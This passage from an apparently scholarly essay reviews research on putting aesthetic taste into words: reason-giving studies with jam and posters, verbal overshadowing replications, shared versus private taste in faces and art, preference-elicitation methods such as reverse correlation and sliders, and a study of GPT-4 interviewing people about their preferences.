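In the first study, 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam. The jams were widely spaced in a ranking by *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, which Wilson and Schooler used as expert opinion. Students who only tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts. The correlation was 0.55, according to Jonah Lehrer's book *How We Decide*, as summarised in Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*. Students who had also analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts.

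In the second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the courses, some rated every course on every attribute, and a control group did neither. This time, student evaluations of the courses served as the expert opinion. Both groups that reflected made choices that matched those evaluations less well than the control group's did.

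Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons can draw attention to criteria that don't deserve much weight, whereas rating every attribute can make judgements more moderate, so that the options seem alike. Someone who scores ten aspects of each course, for example, will probably find something to like in most courses. An interviewer who replaces "why?" with a checklist may therefore still distort people's preferences.

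Expert opinion is a poor standard for taste. A student who prefers the jam that experts rank 32nd may just like it, which is not a mistake. Wilson and several colleagues conceded this point two years later and ran a study that used people's own satisfaction afterwards as the standard.

### Posters to take home

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women studying at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon and two captioned photographs of cats. The 22 women in the reasons group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The 21 in the control group wrote about their choice of university and their career plans. Everyone then rated the posters from 1 to 9.

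The experimenter told the reasons group that she did not need their written answers and threw the answers away. At the end she offered every participant a poster as a surprise gift and left the room while the participant chose. The posters were rolled up blank side out, so she could not see which one each participant took. The researchers later worked out the choices from the number of posters left in each bin. These precautions reduced the pressure on participants to pick the poster they had praised in writing.

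| Poster | Mean liking, control | Mean liking, reasons first | Share choosing it, control | Share choosing it, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Eight of the 22 women who gave reasons took a humorous poster, compared with one of the 21 in the control group. Most of those who gave reasons still took a painting, and the Monet still had their highest average rating.

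Another experimenter telephoned the women an average of 25 days later (much longer for the first eight) and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale combining the answers, the control group averaged 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

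Wilson and colleagues think that the women's usual way of judging pictures returned once they stopped analysing them, and that some then regretted their choice. They ruled out two simpler explanations. Initially, the reasons group rated the poster they took home slightly higher than the control group rated theirs, so they had not started out less keen. The gap between each woman's highest and lowest ratings was about the same in both groups, so giving reasons had not made the posters seem more alike, whereas rating every attribute seems to have had that effect with the courses.

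The choice of humorous posters can't account for the whole drop in satisfaction, because women who gave reasons and still took a painting averaged −0.10, while women in the control group who took a painting averaged 0.23. Some women may have switched from one painting to the other, or explaining may reduce later enjoyment in some other way. The groups are too small to settle the question, as only six women in the reasons group took a humorous poster and answered the telephone. Wilson and colleagues also warn against reading much into this breakdown, because the women chose their own posters instead of being randomly assigned them.

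### Giving weight to what is easy to say

Wilson and colleagues' explanation builds on Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people find reasons by asking what would plausibly cause a feeling. The reasons that come to mind are plausible and easy to put into words, but may have had little to do with the original reaction. Someone trying to say why she likes a Monet might notice that the subject is a haystack and that she doesn't much care for some of the colours. If she then trusts these reasons, she will like the painting less.

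The effect can be expressed as a change in weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman judges posters by mood, which she finds hard to describe, and by subject, which she finds easy. She gives a Monet 9 for mood and 4 for subject, and a cat poster 3 for mood and 8 for subject. If mood normally has 80% of the weight and subject has the rest, the Monet scores 8 and the cat poster 4. If writing reasons cuts the weight of mood to 30%, the Monet scores 5.5 and the cat poster 6.5, so she takes the cat poster home, although her ratings for mood and subject have not changed. When the weight of mood returns to 80% a few weeks later, the cat poster's score drops back to 4.

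The women's written reasons fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. The balance of reasons thus favoured the humorous posters, though the control group overwhelmingly preferred the paintings. An assistant scored how favourable each woman's reasons sounded, and those scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings the woman gave afterwards.

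That correlation does not prove that the reasons changed the ratings, because people who like a poster will also write nice things about it. The random assignment to groups is better evidence, since it shows that giving reasons made a difference. But the researchers did not measure what each woman liked beforehand, so they could not tell whose preference had changed or whether it had moved towards her reasons.

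The 0.93 also matters for how to test for a tacit preference. A listener who read these women's reasons would have predicted their upcoming ratings well, and an investigator might have concluded that the women could put their taste into words. But giving the reasons may have helped to produce the ratings. Held-out choices made straight after an interview can therefore make the interview seem to capture people's preferences better than it does. Choices made before the interview avoid this problem, and choices made some weeks later reduce it.

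Giving reasons seemed to affect women less if they knew more about art. Among women who had taken few or no art courses, the paintings' average rating was 7.39 in the control group and 5.56 in the reasons group, while the humorous posters' was 3.63 in the control group and 6.08 in the reasons group. Among those who had taken more courses, the paintings' rating hardly differed between the groups (6.25 and 6.50), and the humorous posters' was less than a point higher in the reasons group. Later satisfaction followed the same pattern. However, the difference between the two levels of knowledge was not statistically reliable for either measure, and the first eight women had not answered the question about courses. An earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson and others had found that giving reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew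 a lot. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well hold more consistent beliefs about it, so any reasons they think of will agree with their feelings.

The effect of explaining a preference also depends on the object. Wilson and colleagues expect it to do little harm with a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. Even a false reason does no harm if it agrees with the feeling. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it, though she would still mislead an interviewer who used her answer to predict which other paintings she would like.

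### Describing a face or a wine

In a related experiment on memory in 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less accurate, an effect the researchers named verbal overshadowing.

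Verbal overshadowing is evidence that describing something can interfere with remembering it, but it is not direct evidence about taste. A witness trying to recognise a robber in a line-up must compare the faces with one she can no longer see, and there is a right answer, whereas someone choosing a poster can look at all the options and has no right answer to find. Describing something might still affect memory and taste for the same reason. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, mentions the idea that describing a face gets people to examine it feature by feature, and that they continue to do so at the line-up. A reader who has just listed the features of one paragraph might judge the next in the same piecemeal way, much as Polanyi feared, but a line-up experiment can't show whether she does.

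Later studies often found smaller effects. Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, give the results of two rounds in which a large group of laboratories repeated the robbery experiment with a plan registered in advance. Because of a mistake in the protocol, people in the first round described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later. The laboratories then ran a second round with the original timing.

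| | Description straight after the video, line-up 20 minutes later | Description 20 minutes after the video, line-up straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Drop in correct identifications | 4 points | 16 points |
| Drop in the closest 1990 experiment | 22 points | 25 points |

The 4-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points, so it is probably real but of little practical importance. No single laboratory in that round could have established it. In *Verbal overshadowing*, Zwaan (2014), whose laboratory took part and who had expected no effect, points out that every laboratory's own confidence interval included zero. Counting successes and failures would have suggested a clear failure to replicate. Daniel Simons, who edited the project, says in APS's *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect* that earlier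 studies had used samples too small to detect the effect reliably or measure it precisely.

Because of the mistake, the two rounds differ in how long people waited both before and after describing the robber, so it is unclear which wait matters. A break after the description would avoid the harm if it comes from describing something just before the test, but not if it comes from describing a memory that is already 20 minutes old.

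In the replications, describing the robber made people more likely to say that he wasn't in the line-up, but no more likely to pick the wrong man. Describing him could have made witnesses more cautious without harming their memory. However, Schooler notes that one of the 1990 experiments found the effect even though people could not answer "not present". That experiment was smaller and used photographs instead of the video.

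Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, compared three groups who differ in how well they can describe what they taste: people who did not drink wine, regular drinkers with no training, and trained experts. They predicted that describing a wine would make people worse at recognising it if they could taste more than they could put into words. The regular drinkers did get worse at recognising a wine after describing it, but the experts and the non-drinkers did not. On this account, the people most at risk are those with long experience of something and few words for it, such as a reader who can say only that some paragraphs flow.

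The wine result is less secure than the one for faces. BPS reports that Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tried to replicate it with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who were not experts. Their results suggested that describing a wine may instead help people tell it from others.

### Skills and tastes that people learned to describe

Wine experts learned their vocabulary from other people. Teaching can also supply words for a skill that its best practitioners cannot describe. Hatcheries employ people to tell male chicks from female ones on the day they hatch. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that the experts often say they have no idea how they do it. One sexer recalled a colleague telling him, "There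 was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar showed 18 pictures of chicks' rear ends to people who had never sexed chicks, and gave them written instructions on what to look for. The instructions significantly improved the novices' performance, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*. Much of what looked like an inexpressible skill was thus a rule that someone else could put into words, though the experts never had. An interviewer who stopped at "I just knew" would have missed it. The novices were judging only pictures, however, and still could not have kept up with a professional handling live birds.

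A rule that describes someone's taste can be checked only against her own choices, whereas a rule for sexing chicks can be checked against the chicks' actual sex. If explaining her taste changes those choices, the standard for checking the rule changes during the investigation. The chick study is therefore good evidence that an outsider can describe a skill, but weaker evidence that a person can describe her own taste without altering it.

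Maeno and Ohsawa (2018), in *Reflective visualization and verbalization of unconscious preference*, tried to help people put their taste in art into words. First, 32 people looked at 50 artworks and marked the ones they preferred. A program then grouped artworks that tended to appeal to the same people. It measured the resemblance between two artworks by dividing the number of people who chose both by the number who chose at least one. The program drew the groups as a diagram and linked each person to one group it classed as a strong preference and another it classed as a weak one.

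Eleven of the 32 then discussed the diagrams in groups of two to five for 60 to 90 minutes. Some described their taste differently afterwards. One had said that composition mattered more to them than colour, but by the end said that the flow of lines or brushstrokes decided how comfortable a picture made them feel. Another could not at first imagine an artwork they would dislike, then realised that they disliked primary colours such as red and yellow. Seven of the eleven said that talking about whether they liked their weakly preferred group had made them aware of something about their taste.

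Maeno and Ohsawa concluded that people learn more about their taste by explaining weak preferences alongside strong ones. But the program treated a choice as stronger the fewer other people had made it, so a "strong" preference was an unusual one. Nobody had asked the participants how strongly they liked anything. Talking about the gap between one's usual choices and a less typical group may well still be useful.

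The discussions had no control group, and the researchers did not test whether the new descriptions predicted further choices. The participant who came to talk about brushstrokes may therefore have discovered what he had always responded to, or he may have adopted a reason that sounded good in the group, as the women with the posters seem to have done. Maeno and Ohsawa acknowledge that becoming aware of a preference may change it. To tell discovery from change, an investigator could leave some artworks out of the diagrams and test whether a person's description from before or after the discussion better predicts the choices that person made about those artworks before the discussion.

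### How far to trust the advice to collect choices first

An interviewer who wants to record an existing taste should collect the choices before asking for reasons. This matters most for things like pictures, music or prose, where the features that are easiest to name may misrepresent what the person likes, and for people who have plenty of experience but little vocabulary. It matters less for practical objects such as can openers. If the interviewer has to ask something before the person chooses, "How does this paragraph make you feel?" may be a safer question than "Why do you like it?" Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which people focused on how they felt without trying to explain it, and their attitudes did not shift as they do when people give reasons.

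Waiting a few minutes between giving reasons and choosing may not be enough. Repeating the analysis doesn't seem to solve the problem either, since Wilson and a colleague found that attitudes changed about as much after four separate sessions of giving reasons as after one.

The evidence behind this advice is thin. The jam, course and poster studies involved 335 students in all and came from overlapping teams. No direct replication of the jam or poster study has come to light, though one may exist. The jam study's status as a classic (the psychologists Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel base a teaching demonstration on it) doesn't make up for the lack of a replication. In the poster study, the share of women who chose a painting differed between groups by about 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way. The original estimates for verbal overshadowing also came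 from small samples, and they shrank in replications, one from 25 points to 16 and the other from 22 to 4. The effect of giving reasons on people's choices could easily shrink as much.

These studies do not show that people should decide without thinking. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that difficult decisions require conscious thought. A tenant comparing two leases has facts to work out, so reflection can correct her first impression, whereas the women choosing posters mainly had to decide which one they would enjoy looking at.

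Collecting choices first takes an interviewer almost no extra effort, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. But in research, someone who has just made several hundred choices may notice a pattern in them and describe that, so her words no longer show what talking alone would have revealed. Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning people to talk first or choose first, and giving everyone the same pairs. If the two groups choose alike, the conversation probably did little to shift their preferences, at least on average. Researchers who had a language model ask the questions checked for such a shift. Repeating some of the pairs a month later would also show whether the people who talked first had gone back to an earlier preference.

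## Experiments on looks, sounds and faces

The women who took home posters rated each picture only once, so nobody could tell how consistent their taste was. Psychologists who study beauty check this by having people rate the same pictures twice.

### How steady taste is, and how much of it people share

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, had 31 people rate 77 photographs of faces from 1 (not attractive) to 7 (very attractive), and again a week later in a new order. A person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74 on average, while the ratings of two different people correlated at about 0.40.

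These two correlations let us separate shared taste from private taste. If two people's ratings correlate 0.40, shared standards account for about 40% of the variation in either person's ratings. All the taste that stays stable from one week to the next, shared or private, accounts for 74%, and the remaining 26% is noise. The 34-point difference between 74% and 40% is private taste, a person's reliable tendency to like some faces more than most people do and others less. Private taste is therefore 34/74, or 46%, of a person's stable taste. Hönekopp's fuller calculation gives 49%.

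Averaging people's ratings of faces hides disagreement between them. Researchers had long claimed that people largely agree about faces, because the average ratings from one group of judges closely match those from another. Hönekopp points out that if 80 judges' ratings correlated only 0.10 with one another, their averages would still have a reliability of 0.90.

Hönekopp ran two more experiments. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same design to compare faces with abstract paintings.

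| What people rated | Same person, a week apart | Two different people | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| White faces (Hönekopp) | 0.74 | 0.39–0.40 | 49% |
| Asian, Black and white faces, with judges from all three groups (Hönekopp) | 0.72 | 0.31–0.34 | 56% |
| White faces, 100 student judges (Hönekopp) | 0.73 | 0.42–0.43 | 44% |
| Male faces, female judges (Leder and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.48–0.58 | 36% |
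| Abstract paintings, the same female judges (Leder and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.19–0.21 | 74% |

People agreed with each other far less about abstract paintings than about faces, but each person was almost as consistent in judging paintings as in judging faces. Careless answers therefore can't explain their disagreement over paintings. When people judged gender from faces, where there is a fact to agree on, agreement between people was almost as high as consistency within a person. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* found a correlation of 0.87 within a person and 0.79 between people for gender, compared with 0.62 and 0.37 for how dominant a face looked.

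Leder and colleagues told half of their 95 participants to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as others would. (The private shares in the table come from the other half, while the correlations cover everyone.) The average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings, so people knew the common standard for faces well enough to apply it.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared more kinds of picture and found that people were about equally consistent with themselves on all of them. To measure agreement between people, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, which gives higher numbers than comparing two people. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated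 these correlations from the published data and got 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.40 for the insides of buildings, 0.38 for the outsides, and 0.31 for artworks. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) announced that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. This exaggerates, since a correlation of 0.31 means that people tend to agree a little.

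Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, had earlier found high agreement about real-world scenes but not about abstract images. They suggested that people agree about scenes partly because they share associations with them. Most people prefer a picture of a garden to one of a car park, for instance, and could easily say so. If this is right, the preferences that are hardest to put into words may be mostly matters of individual taste, especially for pictures without a subject.

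Vessel and colleagues think that people agree more about natural things than about human creations. Bruder and colleagues tested whether this holds for sounds. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same material as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and speaking the words as if to an adult or an infant. The 62 listeners had highly individual preferences in every style. They agreed about opera roughly as much as about lullabies, and less about pop, although the researchers had predicted the most agreement about lullabies and the least about opera.

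The private share also depends on how different the examples are. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces of middling average attractiveness, private taste made up 84% of stable taste, compared with 35% among the most and least attractive faces together. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but people had much less to agree about when all the faces had similar average ratings. Similarly, when an editor shows a reader two decent versions of one paragraph, most people would see little difference in quality between them, so the reader's choice depends on private taste.

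Choices between pictures can be consistent too. Parikh (2020), in *Predicting A Creator's Preferences In, and From, Interactive Generative Art*, asked 311 people to choose from pairs of abstract, computer-generated pictures. The pictures in each pair differed in one respect, such as colour, line thickness or how densely they filled the canvas. Everyone made each comparison three times, with new pictures each time. Parikh could predict the third choice from the first two with 81% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing the standard version.

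Parikh also asked participants about their tastes in food, music, clothes, interior design and painting. Their answers did not predict their choices between the pictures better than chance, so asking people about their general tastes may reveal little about what they like in a particular kind of picture. However, Parikh did not ask participants what they liked about these pictures, and someone who kept choosing thick lines could probably have said that she liked them.

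### Averaging the noise that people choose

Repeated ratings show that a person has a steady taste, but not what it consists of. Reverse correlation is a method for working this out from the person's choices between noisy versions of one image. For example, it can be used to find out what someone considers an attractive face.

1. He takes a single photograph, often a blurred average of many faces.
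2. For each trial, a computer generates a random pattern of light and dark patches. It adds the pattern to the face to make one version and subtracts it to make the other, so that wherever one version is lighter, the other is darker.
3. The participant picks the more attractive version. She does this for several hundred pairs, each with a new pattern.
4. The computer averages the patterns from all the versions she picked, and adds the result to the original face.

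The light and dark patches cancel out except where brightness affected her choices. For example, if she tended to pick versions with darker eyebrows, the final image has darker eyebrows, even if she never noticed them.

A preference can affect choices only slightly. Suppose that each patch is either 1 unit lighter or 1 unit darker than the original, and that a participant picks the version with the darker eyebrow 55% of the time. The versions she picks will then average 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10 units darker at that patch. After 100 pairs, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.10 units, so the eyebrow doesn't stand out. After 900 pairs, chance moves it by only about 0.03. In an image with thousands of patches, some will still stand out by chance, so a second group often rates the finished image.

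The finished image shows exactly where the face should be darker and by how much, which a phrase like "a kind face" doesn't specify. But this doesn't make her preference tacit, because she might have said "I like dark eyebrows" if asked.

Averaging each patch separately also misses preferences for combinations. Someone may like heavy eyebrows on a broad face and thin ones on a narrow face. The two preferences cancel out in the average, so the final image shows no preference about eyebrows. Reverse correlation can therefore miss the preferences that would take longest to describe. Opposite tastes also cancel out if the experimenter pools several people's choices.

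### Adjusting one dimension at a time

Reverse correlation also uses choices inefficiently, because each new pattern is random regardless of what the participant has already picked. In 2008, Adam Sanborn and Thomas Griffiths introduced Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, a method that builds on earlier choices. A participant chooses between two options, then between the one she picked and a new variation on it. Over many rounds, the options get closer to what she is looking for. In *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues cite a study in which this method outperformed reverse correlation, but note that each choice between two options still yields very little information.

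Harrison and colleagues' own method replaces the pair with a slider. In their experiment on musical chords, it worked like this:

1. The computer plays a chord of three notes. The lowest is the bass, and the other two start at random distances above it, between 0.5 and 11 semitones. (A semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano.)
2. The first participant gets a slider that changes the pitch of one upper note. She moves it until the chord sounds as pleasant as possible.
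3. The next participant hears the chord she settled on and gets a slider for the other upper note.
4. The chord keeps passing from person to person, with the two sliders taking turns, for 40 steps.

The researchers ran 50 such chains with 134 people. They assume that each position i on the slider has a value u_i, which measures how well it meets the goal, and that people usually but not always choose a position with a high value:

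P(position i) = exp(γu_i) / Σ_j exp(γu_j)

The denominator sums over every position on the slider, and γ measures how reliably people choose the best one. If γ is 1 and a slider has three positions, with values of 0, 1 and 2, people choose them about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. With two positions, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If people behave as the formula assumes, a long enough chain visits each chord in proportion to exp(γu), so chords that turn up often are the ones people find pleasant.

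The sliders moved continuously, but the notes clustered at whole numbers of semitones, as on a piano. Participants tended to avoid distances of 1 and 6 semitones, which Western listeners usually find harsh. The combinations they favoured included the major triad, the most familiar chord in Western music, whose upper notes are 4 and 7 semitones above the bass. A new group of 168 people found chords from later in the chain more pleasant than earlier ones.

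The chord experiment recovered preferences that other people already had words for. Participants didn't need to know what a semitone was, and most of them probably couldn't have explained how to build a major triad, but any music teacher could.

The results of the experiment on emotion in speech are harder to put into words. Participants adjusted seven properties of a recorded sentence, including its speed, pitch and loudness, until the speaker sounded angry, happy or sad. They made sad speech slow and quite unsteady from moment to moment, with little variation in pitch. Slower versions of sad speech tended to be more unsteady (a correlation of 0.28), but the two properties were unrelated for anger and happiness. A listener asked what sadness sounds like might well say "slow", but would be less likely to mention the relationship between speed and unsteadiness.

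In the experiment on faces, 293 people used sliders to adjust pictures from an image generator until the faces looked, for example, attractive, serious or trustworthy. Each slider controlled one of ten statistical dimensions of the generator, which don't necessarily correspond to anything with a name. A separate group of raters found that the faces already matched the adjectives well after each dimension had been adjusted once. Harrison and colleagues warn that white faces were common in the results partly because of the photographs used to train the generator. Participants could only choose faces that the generator could produce.

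Harrison and colleagues did not ask participants to describe a pleasant chord or an attractive face, so the experiments show that adjustment can recover a preference without words, but not that participants would have been unable to describe it. A chain that passes from person to person also recovers mainly the preferences they share. The formula treats differences between people as noise, and in the face experiment the researchers also averaged five people's answers at each step. For faces, this discards the individual taste that makes up a third to a half of each person's stable preferences.

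A chain can also use one participant throughout, as in the main speech experiment, and could then recover that person's own taste. Harrison and colleagues mention this possibility, but they analysed the results for the whole group.

### Predicting similarity and beauty from descriptions

Other researchers have asked how much of a perceptual judgement words can predict. In *Words are all you need?* (2022), Raja Marjieh, who also helped to develop the slider method, and his colleagues studied judgements of how similar two things are. Asking people to compare every pair soon becomes impractical, because 50,000 images make about 1.25 billion pairs. The researchers propose collecting descriptions of the individual items and having a language model compare those, so the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to the number of items. They checked the predictions against sets in which people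 had judged every pair, and present the method as efficient and accurate.

Similarity is easier to capture in words than preference. Two photographs of a misty lake may look alike to everyone, yet one person may love both and another find both dull. When words predict similarity well, they have probably captured much of what people noticed in the pictures, but they may not have captured what people liked.

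Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, tried to predict the average beauty ratings of 900 photographs, each rated by at least 100 people. Each neural network they used converted every photograph into a long list of numbers, and they then used a regression to find which numbers went with high ratings. None of the networks had previously been trained on beauty. To test the method, they predicted each photograph's rating from a regression fitted to the other 899.

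The researchers compared networks trained only on images with networks trained on images and captions together. They also had a program write a caption for each photograph and tried to predict the rating from the caption alone.

| What the prediction used | Explainable variation in average beauty ratings that it accounted for |
|---|---|
| The image, with the best network trained on images alone | 75% |
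| The image, with CLIP networks trained on images and captions | 81–87% |
| The caption alone, in the main experiment | 39% |
| The same caption, counting words only | 19% |
| The caption alone, with the best captioning program and language model | 60% |

(Explainable variation leaves out the small part of the ratings that is noise. The 60% comes from the paper's table of results, though its text says that no combination exceeded 58%.)

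CLIP's advantage over the best image-only network could come from its design or training images rather than from language. OpenAI had not released the 400 million captioned images it used to train CLIP, so Conwell and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and were trained on the same 15 million images. Training with captions improved predictions by about 7 percentage points. Language therefore seems to help a network represent what makes pictures beautiful, but a network can learn most of this without words.

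Conwell and colleagues suggest measuring how much of beauty is hard to put into words by comparing how well it can be predicted from an image and from the image's caption. The gap between the two depends heavily on who or what writes the caption. In the main experiment, predictions from the image beat those from the caption by 46 points, but better captioning programs and language models halved the gap to 23. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones might shrink it further. So far, the gap is only a loose upper limit on what words leave out.

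*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that multimodal language models, newer assistants trained on text and images, systematically overrate how attractive faces are. It suggests that their ratings may reflect people's rating habits, such as giving socially desirable answers, as well as what people find attractive. A model that rated every face one point too high would still rank them correctly, but one that overrated plain faces more than beautiful ones would understate the differences people see.

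Conwell and colleagues' figures also concern average ratings, and an individual's taste is much harder to predict. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the study that collected the ratings, the averages were almost perfectly reliable, but two people's ratings correlated only about 0.40. By the same rough arithmetic as for faces, the averages explain about 40% of the variation in one person's ratings. A network that explains 85% of the variation in the averages would therefore explain only about 34% of the variation in one person's ratings (0.85 × 0.40), and the best captions would explain about 24%.

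### Words from the person whose taste it is

An interviewer needs people to put their taste into words, such as "I like quiet pictures with a lot of sky". The captions in Conwell and colleagues' experiment described the pictures, and the regression inferred the taste from hundreds of ratings. A caption might mention the sky, but not whether it was a reason to like the picture. So even if captions had predicted the ratings perfectly, the raters might have been unable to say what they liked.

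If captions predicted the ratings poorly, that would not prove that the raters couldn't explain their preferences, either. A captioning program might write "a boat on a lake" for a photograph that a rater loved for its stillness, and she might have given that reason at once. An observer's description is therefore a poor guide to what the person could have said, since it may contain more or less.

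The slider method could provide a more direct test. A participant would adjust several chords or faces until she liked them, then describe what she was aiming for. A stranger would set the same sliders using only her description. Weeks later, she would choose between her own versions and the stranger's without knowing which was which. If she usually preferred her own, either the description had left something out or the stranger had misunderstood it. Giving the same description to several strangers could help tell these apart.

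An earlier study of pop singing by Bruder and colleagues comes closer to using people's own words. Listeners rated each voice on ten attributes, such as breathiness, articulation and loudness. These ratings were better predictors of how much they liked the voices than acoustic measurements, including vibrato and tiny irregularities in pitch. At least for these voices, the named attributes captured something about people's taste that the acoustic measurements did not capture.

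However, the researchers had chosen the attributes, and the listeners had already heard the voices they were rating. Someone who likes a voice may also rate its articulation higher, which would make articulation seem to explain the preference.

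## Trials that set talking against choosing

The caption experiments used a program's description of a picture in place of the words of the people who liked it. Researchers who design recommendation systems have tested people's own words more directly, because they want to make good use of the few minutes a new user may give them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model question people for five minutes and then predict judgements it had not seen. They first posted the work in 2023 and called the approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

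### Five minutes with GPT-4

The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had to learn one of three things about a person: which online articles they would like to read, when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text looked to them like well-formed email addresses. After the five minutes, each participant answered yes or no to 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 addresses. Without seeing these answers, GPT-4 predicted them from what the person had told it.

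Each of the 388 participants did one task by one method. The table gives the number of people in each group.

| What the person did for five minutes | Articles | Stealing bread | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled real articles picked at random | 30 | – | – |
| Labelled real articles picked for variety | 31 | – | – |
| Wrote a description of their preferences | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelled examples that GPT-4 made up | 30 | 30 | 20 |
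| Answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answered GPT-4's open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

Labelling examples is a simple form of choosing, and the other three methods are forms of talking. A typical yes-or-no question was whether the person enjoyed articles about health and wellness. A typical open question was what hobbies they had and why they liked them.

For each held-out label, GPT-4 gave a probability that the person would answer yes. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues averaged the scores after each minute of questioning and subtracted the score GPT-4 got before it knew anything about the person. They then measured the area under the resulting curve, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

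Suppose two methods each raise a score by 10 points over five minutes. One gains all 10 points in the first minute, and the other gains 2 points a minute. Measured at the end of each minute, the first method's average gain is 10 points and the second's is only 6. Averaging in this way suits a website whose visitors may leave at any moment, but it is less suitable for studying tacit preferences, because a pattern in someone's choices may not emerge until she has made many.

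By this measure, open questions did better than every baseline for articles and better than written descriptions for email addresses. For stealing bread, they only matched written descriptions. The final scores after five minutes showed the same pattern, but many of the differences were not statistically reliable. Li and colleagues think that questioning helps GPT-4 perform well sooner and that further questions then add little.

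The gains in AUC were also smaller and more erratic, especially for open questions. A listener can raise its average score just by learning that someone says no to most articles, but this doesn't help it tell which articles they would prefer.

People left a lot out of their written descriptions. Participants who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after seeing the test articles. In the task about stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email task, GPT-4 did slightly worse with people's descriptions than with no information, though this may be chance. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". Most likely they hadn't thought of that ending, and a single question about it would have been enough to find out that they accepted it.

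### Why GATE does not settle the matter for taste

Participants judged the articles from the source, the title and a one-paragraph description. Whether someone wants to read an article about tennis depends mostly on its topic, which people can name. Nobody read two versions of the same article and said which was better written. The email task was about people's beliefs about a technical format, which have even less to do with taste.

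The email results also give some support to choosing. Having people accept or reject addresses that GPT-4 had made up was the only method that reliably improved on asking nothing. An odd address can remind someone of a rule they would never have thought to state. However, each group had about 20 people, so the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

The comparison with real examples covered only the article task, because Li and colleagues had no ready collection of examples for the other two. People labelled articles one at a time and never chose between two. GPT-4 then inferred their taste by reading the list of labels, whereas researchers who collect choices usually fit a statistical model to them.

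The trial did not test talking at its best either. Li and colleagues tried letting people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest answer and lost track of the task. So they restricted it to one type of question at a time and told participants not to ask questions back. The trial therefore tested an adaptive questionnaire. Later models may be better at holding a real conversation.

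Li and colleagues also checked whether questioning had changed people's answers, as writing reasons seemed to do for the women choosing posters. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after GPT-4 had questioned them with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were about the same. But if questioning made some people more interested in an article and others less, the changes would cancel out. The comparison group had also just put its preferences into words, so explaining could have changed both groups' answers equally. The 61 people who had only labelled real articles would have been a better comparison group.

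### How much information an answer carries

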